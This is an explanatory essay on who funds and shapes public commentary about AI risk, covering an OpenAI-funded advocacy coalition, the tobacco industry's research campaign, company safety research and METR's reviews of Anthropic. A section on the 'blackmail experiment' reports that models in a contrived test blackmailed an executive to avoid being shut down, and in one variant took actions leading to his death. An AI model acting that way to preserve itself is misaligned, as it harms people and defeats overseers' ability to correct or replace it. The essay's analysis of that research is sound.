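# Who is behind AI risk commentary: provenance, authenticity and public trust

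## What provenance and authenticity mean in the debate over AI risk

The provenance of a message is its author, its funder, and the path by which it reached the reader. A message is authentic, roughly, when the people who appear to be speaking really are, and are speaking for themselves. Both matter in the public argument over the risks of artificial intelligence. Those risks range from the harm chatbots may do to children now to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Companies that sell AI, investors, charities, campaigners, academics and governments all take part in the argument, and many of them spend money on being heard. Most readers cannot test claims about AI systems for themselves, so they judge the claims by who is making them.

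In March 2026 the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition emailed child-safety organisations asking them to endorse a list of policy priorities. Neither the emails nor the coalition's website mentioned OpenAI. OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, according to San Francisco Standard reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Futurism's *Open Secrets* reports that lawyers working for OpenAI founded the coalition. At least two organisations left once they learned of the connection. One nonprofit leader told the Standard it was "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

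The sponsorship was technically public, though. On 9 January, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) had announced in a press release that it and OpenAI jointly backed the California measure behind the campaign. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign-finance form that the company signed later that month, gives the committee's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked up the form could have learned of the sponsorship, but people opening an email from a parents' coalition had no particular reason to look.

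### Five separate questions

Was the coalition's message fake? The word runs together five questions that have different answers here.

1. Who made it? A coalition that OpenAI's lawyers set up.
2. Who paid for it? OpenAI.
3. Did they disclose that? In the state's records, yes. In the emails, no.
4. Does the speaker believe it? Nobody outside the company has shown either way. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in the previous legislative session, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* recounts, which might point to a change of tactics. Companies also change their minds.
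5. Is it true, or, since this was a policy proposal, is it sound? Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* quotes the Standard's description of the priorities as "vague but fairly uncontroversial". Opponents of the related ballot measure thought its protections too narrow and objected that it would limit families' ability to sue. Those are judgements about content, and they would stand or fall the same way whoever had paid.

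Four invented cases show that the answers can vary independently. A virologist has worried for years that AI models could help someone build a pathogen. A safety nonprofit hires her to write about it, and her byline mentions the job. She believes what she writes, but she could still be wrong about the biology. A retired engineer with no funder misreads a test log and posts that a chatbot has copied itself onto the internet. A lobbyist who privately thinks a bill is harmless testifies that it would cost small firms $50,000 a year, and the figure happens to be right. A marketing firm runs an account in the name of a nurse who does not exist and uses it to post an accurate quotation from a company's safety report.

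Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Filings and bank records can show who paid. Outside private correspondence, there is little evidence of what a speaker believes. Whether a claim about AI is true depends on facts about AI, which investigating the speaker's funding won't reveal.

### The vocabulary

A message is organic when the speaker offers it on their own initiative, without payment or direction. It is coordinated when several speakers or organisations plan it together. People often use "coordinated" as an accusation, but the word alone shouldn't be one. In March 2026, for example, the Electronic Privacy Information Center announced that it had joined child-safety and civil society groups in a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw its California ballot initiative (EPIC, 2026). The groups had planned the letter together, and EPIC said so publicly.

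Calling a message inauthentic accuses someone of presenting it under a false identity, or as independent when it is not. The coalition's emails fit this description, at least for recipients who thought they came from an independent group.

Astroturfing is making a sponsored campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. The word is a pun on "grassroots" and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. The word history *Astroturf (Astroturfing)* traces the political use to the *Washington Post* of 7 August 1985, when Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas was receiving a large volume of cards and letters about insurance provisions. He said a Texan can "tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf" and called this "generated mail". The practice is older than the name. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* describes how President Nixon had campaign staff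 send him falsified telegrams of support.

Bentsen's mail also shows that the category is not clear-cut. In 1986 his office received 190 coupons that readers had clipped from a liquor-industry advertisement against higher alcohol taxes. Senders had changed the wording on a third of them to support the taxes, using the sponsor's coupons to express their own opinions.

A sockpuppet is an account that someone runs under an invented identity to hide who is speaking. The nurse above is one, and so is an account run on somebody else's behalf that poses as an AI "doomer" (a person convinced that AI will end in catastrophe). Astroturfing doesn't require sockpuppets. The Parents & Kids coalition sought the endorsement of real organisations, which made it more persuasive than invented supporters would have.

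Two American legal forms, the super PAC and the dark-money group, come up often where politics is involved. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates and must report its donors. A dark-money group is a nonprofit that can spend on political messages without publicly naming its donors. If a dark-money group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit but may not reveal who funded it. The two forms differ only in disclosure, so a group's legal form doesn't indicate whether its messages are accurate.

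### Who speaks about AI risk, and what they stand to gain

In 2023 the essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* could sort the debate into three camps. By November 2026 Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, needed six for American politics alone, and McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the broadcaster NPR, likewise rejected the picture of two opposing sides. Kate Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, and labels such as "Tech Right" and "AI Populists" are hers. Adding companies and governments as speakers in their own right gives roughly this map:

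| Group | What its members tend to argue | What they stand to gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind) | AI is powerful and carries risks that a careful developer can manage; they disagree about how much law they need | Sales, investment, a reputation for care, rules they can live with |
| Investors and their political groups, such as the Leading the Future network | AI means abundance; regulation protects incumbents and helps China; one federal law should override the states | Returns on their AI holdings, lighter regulation |
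| Safety nonprofits and their donors | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so frontier companies need binding rules now | Grants, jobs, influence over policy; for some donors, the value of shares in AI companies |
| AI ethics critics | Discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms deserve the attention that talk of extinction takes up | Research money, press coverage and regulatory priority for their own field |
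| Populist campaigners, left and right | The trouble is who controls AI, or the data centre next door | Votes, members, donations, protection for jobs |
| Governments | Public safety, national security and growth, in proportions that shift | Regulatory power, a lead over rival states, credit with voters |

Every group in the table has a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, career or other stake that could bias what someone studies, finds or says, whether or not it does. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also heads a company that provides age verification, which the California measure would have made more valuable. That is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that he backed the measure for that reason. Reporters and watchdogs have a conflict of interest too, since exposing a hidden sponsor brings them readers and donations.

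The groups overlap more than a table can show. Gage records $25 million to Leading the Future from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. On the other side, she records $40 million from Anthropic to Public First Action, a nonprofit in a network that wants binding rules for frontier companies. Guardrails Alliance, which aims to make AI-industry money politically toxic, draws on AI-industry employees as well as teachers' unions. So a reader who knows that a message is "funded by AI money" still can't tell which side it is on. Gage similarly criticizes a campaign-finance tracker that sorts committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", because the "pro-safety" column contains two factions with different donors and different theories of what is wrong.

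### The tobacco precedent

People who suspect an industry of buying commentary about its own risks usually have tobacco in mind. In December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature", according to a memo quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) explains that John W. Hill, who ran the firm, saw advertising as inadequate because it was self-interested by definition, whereas science had a reputation for disinterestedness. Hill convinced the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer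 and colleagues, 2024).

The companies therefore created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. On 4 January 1954 the companies announced the committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that appeared in 448 newspapers. They maintained that nobody had proved smoking causes lung cancer and that the question needed more research. The industry held to this "open question" position for more than forty years, according to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009).

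The research funding was real, and Tobacco Tactics puts the disclosed total at over $300 million across about four decades. But in 1959 the committee's scientific director listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. A study of heredity and cancer can be good science, but the choice of subjects was deceptive, and so was citing the sums spent as a sign that the answer must still be unknown.

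The five questions have an odd mix of answers for the Frank Statement. The companies signed it, so it had no hidden sponsor, but they did not believe it, and it was false. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief summarising the trial court's findings, notes that by then the companies had already "documented a large number of known carcinogens" in cigarette smoke. Other bodies did conceal their sponsors. The companies designed the Center for Indoor Air Research to "hide" their involvement in work on secondhand smoke. Indoor Air International presented itself as a learned society while two tobacco companies funded it and an industry law firm ran it and handled the bills.

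Establishing what the companies had believed took a lawsuit with a nine-month trial, live testimony from 84 witnesses and nearly 14,000 exhibits, many of them internal documents. Arguments about whether an AI executive is sincere seldom rest on comparable evidence.

The sugar industry did this before the tobacco industry. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* documents that sugar producers set up a research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee began work, and that the committee later hired the foundation's first scientific director. Writers on AI now often borrow the precedent and sometimes reverse it. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, for example, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies play up future danger, whereas tobacco companies played down present harm. Either kind of resemblance is a reason to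 look for documentary evidence but can't replace it.

### The genetic fallacy, and why the source still counts

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from, as in "OpenAI paid for the coalition, so age checks on chatbots are a bad idea." The sponsor's identity does not change how age checks affect children or privacy. Accepting a claim because the speaker is unpaid is the same mistake.

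Most readers can't check what age checks do, however, so they have to rely on someone's word. That word is stronger evidence if the speaker would be unlikely to give it were the claim false. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the probability of the evidence under one explanation by its probability under another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, and its developer announces that it is. If developers make that announcement 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2. Multiplying the reader's even odds by 1.2 raises their confidence only to about 54%. Now suppose the announcement comes instead from an outside tester, who would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The ratio is then 9, and the reader's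 confidence should rise to 90%.

This is also the clearest account of what a hidden sponsor does wrong. If the developer secretly writes the tester's reports, the reader becomes 90% confident that the chatbot is safe, when the evidence justifies only 54%. The chatbot may still be safe, but by hiding its role, the developer keeps the reader from judging how much weight to give the reports.

Hidden coordination can also make readers too confident, because they count one verdict as several. If three parents' groups each look into the chatbot separately, and each favourable verdict has a ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to 8 and the reader's confidence rises to about 89%. If all three signed a sponsor's text without looking into anything, their verdicts together are worth at most one, and the reader's confidence should be no higher than 67%. An openly joint letter doesn't cause this error, because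 readers can see that it is one letter.

The source matters much less once readers can examine the evidence directly. If a company publishes a safety test in enough detail for a rival to rerun it, and the rival gets the same result, readers have little reason to doubt that result just because they distrust the company. They may still have reason to question which tests the company chose to run. For example, even if every paper on heredity that the tobacco committee paid for had been correct, readers would have been no closer to knowing what cigarettes do.

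## Safety research produced by AI companies

Frontier AI companies do much of the research on whether their own models are safe. They publish some of it in scientific papers and most of the rest in system cards, which accompany new models and describe how they were tested, and risk reports, which argue that a company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This research carries the company's name, so readers seldom need to worry about a hidden sponsor. But the company pays the researchers, owns the model they study and decides what to release, and most readers can't rerun the tests.

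Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 specialists in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*. One of them, a policy manager at a nonprofit, complained that everyone assumes the labs have the best scientists and must know what they are talking about, even though the labs have a business incentive to make their models look robust. Bo and colleagues also stress the value of the companies' research talent and data on how people really use AI.

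### Where a company's interest can enter

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies have favoured research on users over research on products. Facebook, for instance, produced a study arguing that users were more responsible for polarization than its algorithm was. The tobacco committee's interest in heredity similarly drew attention away from the product. A company studying whether its chatbot is bad for teenagers could ask which teenagers get into trouble with chatbots, or which features of the chatbot get teenagers into trouble. Both questions are worth asking, but a study of teenagers will mostly produce advice for parents, while a study of features could cost the company money.

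Most of the article's cases come from social media, and its authors chose them to support an argument, so the article is better evidence of what can happen than of how often AI companies do it. As academics, they would also benefit from the wider access to data that they call for.

A company may prefer not to collect the data its safety researchers need. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual-reality devices. Meta responded that any deletion of data would have been to protect minors' privacy.

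A study's design can determine much of its result. If a company asks teenagers to give up its chatbot for two weeks and they feel no better, it hasn't learned much, because harm that built up over years may not reverse that quickly. The statistical threshold also matters. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally require a value below 0.05. Meta's researchers accepted anything below 0.1 in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being. Meta and outside academics used a much stricter standard in a joint study of the 2020 election. They found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of effects tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the effect as not significant. Correcting is good practice, and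 the difference in standards need not have been deliberate, but a value of 0.076 would have counted as significant under the threshold Meta used for benefits.

Scientists at technology companies generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need internal approval to publish, so a company can mislead readers by choosing which real results to release. If ten teams separately test ten safety features, none of which works, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one feature appears to work is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the company publishes only that result, readers will see a sound-looking study of a useless feature. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect similar selection behind a Facebook paper on a measure that seemed to reduce hate speech, because they know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed. Only internal records could confirm the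 suspicion.

An AI company also chooses how to describe its findings. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but it gave readers a less accurate picture than the company had.

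Journalists and video-makers then retell the study, usually in far fewer words, and the company has little say over what they keep.

### Why outsiders often cannot repeat the work

Some company research is easy to repeat. If a test consists of sending prompts to a public model, anyone with the prompts and an account can rerun it. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed put the cost of computational work at under $1,000 a paper. Studies of people can cost much more. Another interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how humans interact with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000.

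Even outsiders with enough money often can't check a company's research, because they lack access to the models or data. They can't rerun a test on an unreleased model, or check a claim about how people use a chatbot without seeing the conversations. Companies also update and withdraw models, so a test that anyone could run last year may be impossible to repeat exactly today.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Conversations are private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Readers usually can't tell which of these reasons explains a gap in a report.

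Sharing data with outsiders is a limited remedy because the company still controls what they can find. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. They had produced several papers before anyone discovered that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no indication that the omission was intentional.

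In the 2020 election collaboration, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent rapporteur called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, but readers of the published papers only learned about them later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while their pollution is being measured. Someone who reran the analysis perfectly could still have come away with the same wrong idea of how the platform normally works.

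### What researchers have measured

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company funders in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They found company funding in 0.6% of the papers from 1998, 4% from 2016, 11% from 2020 and 9% from 2022. These figures are minimums, since authors sometimes forget to name a funder and may not mention free computing power or access to models. They also exclude work that companies publish only on their own websites, including a lot of safety research. Gnewuch and Ruas think the fall after 2020 may partly reflect companies moving to such channels.

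Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no listed funder. This gap doesn't show that funding causes citations, because companies may recruit people who are already well connected, and they release widely cited tools such as Meta's PyTorch software library. The correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133, so funding type explains under 2% of the variation (the square of the correlation), not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas report. They also call industry-funded research increasingly insular because it cites other industry-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average. But by the same measure, publicly funded papers and those with no listed funder cite their own group even more.

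None of this shows whether the findings favour whoever paid for them, which researchers have measured directly in medicine. Sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than other studies do, a pattern called the funding effect. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled comparisons of company-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 of 100 independently funded trials found that a treatment worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored trials would.

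The sponsored studies looked no worse than the rest on the standard checks for bias, so their advantage may come from decisions those checks don't cover, such as what to compare a drug with and which trials to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe another way companies can influence research, called industrial selection. A company finds scientists whose honest views and methods already suit it, funds them, and leaves them alone. The money helps their careers, and over time the field contains more people who think as they do.

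Neither Bak-Coleman and colleagues nor Gnewuch and Ruas measure a funding effect in AI safety research. The closest figure comes from an earlier study that Gnewuch and Ruas summarise. It found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and societal implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. The figure does not cover what those papers concluded.

A Cochrane-style comparison would need many tests of the same question by companies and by independent researchers. It would also need a definition of "favourable", which is harder to settle here than in medicine. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI company could gain from a finding that its model is safe and might also gain from a finding that it is alarmingly capable. For now, I wouldn't apply the 1.27 figure to AI.

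### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of AI agents, which are models that can take actions, such as sending email, without a person approving each one. The study gave models access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese essay on who is manufacturing anxiety about AI, reports that the study tested 16 models from several companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

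The researchers had deliberately left the models almost no legitimate options. When they removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's, no model resorted to blackmail. Anthropic also wrote that it had never seen this behaviour in real deployments.

The 96% figure describes how often the model chose blackmail in that situation. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often the situation comes up, which the experiment couldn't estimate. If one deployment in a million resembled the test (an invented figure), and models behaved as they did in the test, we would expect about 0.96 cases of blackmail per million deployments. The experiment did show that models from several companies would turn to blackmail without anyone telling them to, which is relevant to deciding whether to give agents access to more email.

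Anthropic had a stake in how it presented the results. Its system card for Claude 4 had already described Claude blackmailing an engineer. The programmer Simon Willison notes that this attracted a lot of media attention, and that in the June publication Anthropic emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own models. Including competitors' models made the experiment more informative, and it also meant that Anthropic was not the only company embarrassed by the results.

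Huxiu's essay argues that headlines and short videos repeated the 96% figure but left out the conditions behind it, without anyone needing to lie. Press coverage was more mixed. Fortune (2025) covered a variant in which most models took actions that led to the executive's death, and quoted Anthropic's description of the set-up as "extremely contrived". The Jerusalem Post mentioned the simulated setting but reported misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". This wording suggests that Claude misbehaved in almost every situation the researchers tried, but the figure refers to repeated runs of one situation.

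The most successful retelling may be a YouTube video by Drew Spartz, whose channel, Species, covers AI safety. By Spartz's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the video flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". He had found the lethal variant deep in Anthropic's paper. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original study, also uses "murder" to describe one of its scenarios. But the new title promoted a variant that Anthropic considered even less probable than the blackmail scenario. It is uncertain whether the new word brought in the viewers, because the video could have taken off for other reasons and Spartz had no copy with the old title for comparison.

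Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They describe different failures in new simulations, but caution that their failure rates are rough because they were looking for failures.

### Findings held back and findings that embarrass

WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. According to its sources, at least two members of the economic research team had left, and one wrote in a parting message that the team was drifting towards advocacy for the company. OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work, including research on where AI may cause disruption. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the unpublished research, because a company might shelve a paper for being unwelcome, weak or both.

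The blackmail study is evidence that Anthropic does not suppress all bad news, since the company announced that its best-known model blackmails people in a test. Anthropic also had no obvious motive to invent such a result, so readers have good reason to believe that the models did what the study describes. Cynics reply that candour is good for a safety-minded brand and that a scheming model sounds powerful. They suspect similar motives behind company leaders' public warnings. The measurement could be accurate even if they are right about the motive.

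The study can't show how many other embarrassing findings Anthropic has kept to itself. But keeping companies out of research wouldn't help, because some evidence exists only inside them. Despite their criticism, Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't want an absolute firewall between industry and academia, because collaborations give academics data they could not otherwise get.

### Disclosure, replication and outside review

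The simplest remedy is a statement of funding and competing interests. Many journals require one, but compliance is poor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people listed on Meta's research blog as recipients of its funding or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta or Facebook as a funder. The comparison is rough because it is between people and publications. More tellingly, they found that some authors disclosed industry funding and then declared no competing interests. The researchers blame lax norms rather than deliberate concealment.

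They want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors repeatedly for disclosures, and to punish failures to disclose, by retraction if necessary. They also point out that journals publishing technology research don't typically require researchers to register experiments in advance, as medicine does for clinical trials, and that journals routinely waive ethics-board approval for industry studies. Registration would help to reveal the nine shelved tests in the earlier example, but a company could still look at the results privately and register the study afterwards.

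A funding statement adds almost nothing to a company's own safety report, because everyone knows who paid. Readers would learn more from knowing how many tests the company ran, who could edit the text, and what they took out.

Replication works best for claims about how available models behave. Lynch and colleagues used an open-source testing tool on models from six developers and published the transcripts, so sceptics can read them and try similar tests. But this was not an outside replication, because Anthropic staff took part and the lead author worked through an Anthropic fellowship.

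Claims about what happens inside a company need somebody to go in and look. METR has done this for Anthropic several times, on terms that varied more than the word "independent" suggests:

- In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that the report leaned on a staff survey with problems of sample size and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that Anthropic had privately supplied the survey questions.
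- For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) worked unpaid and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR signed off on the final text.
- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

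A veto is a problem even if the company never uses it, because readers might not hear about a blocked review.

For METR's November 2026 assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

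Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

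The unredacted parts of the benchmark analysis show how much readers are taking on trust. METR's main benchmark estimate put progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. These estimates support the claim that progress sped up, but they aren't enough to establish that its rate roughly doubled. METR's judgement also drew on evidence that the public can't see. The redactions might protect the world from a faster race or protect Anthropic's lead. Both motives call for hiding the same details, so readers can't tell from the redactions which one mattered more.

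The terms did give METR the important right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what information is missing.

How far to trust METR about the rest depends partly on what it needs from Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. But METR has published unwelcome conclusions, which makes its agreement with the company more credible. The May review is one example. In another, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the company's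 models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

A second evaluator could check METR's reading of the redacted evidence without making it public. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but they could check METR's estimate only if Anthropic showed them the same material.

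## Whether company warnings about AI risk are marketing

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that America's most advanced AI models are dangerous, and called for regulation and independent tests before release. Both companies were also hoping to sell shares on the stock market. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

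Most of this dispute is about whether the speakers believe their own warnings.

### The case that the warnings are marketing

People who call the warnings marketing have several different schemes in mind. In the simplest, companies call their models dangerous to show how powerful they are. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues against this view, which it summarizes as the idea that a model smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your business. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised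 as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signatories were essentially shouting "hold me back!", like a man who doesn't really want a fight.

If these warnings are advertising, investors are one audience for them. According to the Associated Press, the companies used the alarm of September 2026 to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

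A second scheme is distraction. Kayser-Bril points out that in early 2023 European politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes. Then executives began to warn about the end of civilisation. In March 2023 some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. In 2026 Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again distracting from present dangers, such as military AI that already helps to kill people.

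Kayser-Bril's sequence of events suggests that the warnings caused the retreat on the AI Act, but doesn't prove it. Companies that dislike a law can lobby against it directly. He also says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published the May statement, but a nonprofit organised it and many researchers signed it. He observes that the nuclear industry never tried to win people over by talking up catastrophe, and takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. It could equally be a sign that frightening people is a bad way to sell things.

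The accusation of a third scheme, regulatory capture, has the most powerful backers. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) illustrates the term with US airlines, which gained control of the board that regulated them. In 40 years the board never approved a new airline on the main long-distance routes. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", used the term more broadly when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". According to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*, he was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack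 Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

Sacks's argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a safety law costs any developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. The larger company might accept the expense if the law drove the startup out of the market.

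The argument is much weaker if the law exempts small companies. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute and a revenue test of $500 million. If the rules apply only to developers with revenue above that amount, the startup in the example pays nothing, and a company just over $500 million pays 1% of its revenue. Such a rule could still discourage a challenger from growing, but it would do little to protect a monopoly.

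Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with the company. Any attempt by Anthropic to capture the federal government was going badly. Four months after Sacks's post, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

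### Project Glasswing

The critics' strongest example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). It had already found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company limited access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

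When Anthropic launched Mythos, it announced a danger and sold access to the remedy. Huxiu's essay argues that a company that can define a risk gains the power to price it. Sam Altman of OpenAI compared the launch to telling people you have built a bomb and then offering, "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he also granted that some of the safety concerns are real. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and five months later he gave similar warnings himself.

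In its announcement, Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Free credits are also a normal way to win customers, and they cost the seller less than their face value, so the offer does little to settle whether the company's warnings are marketing.

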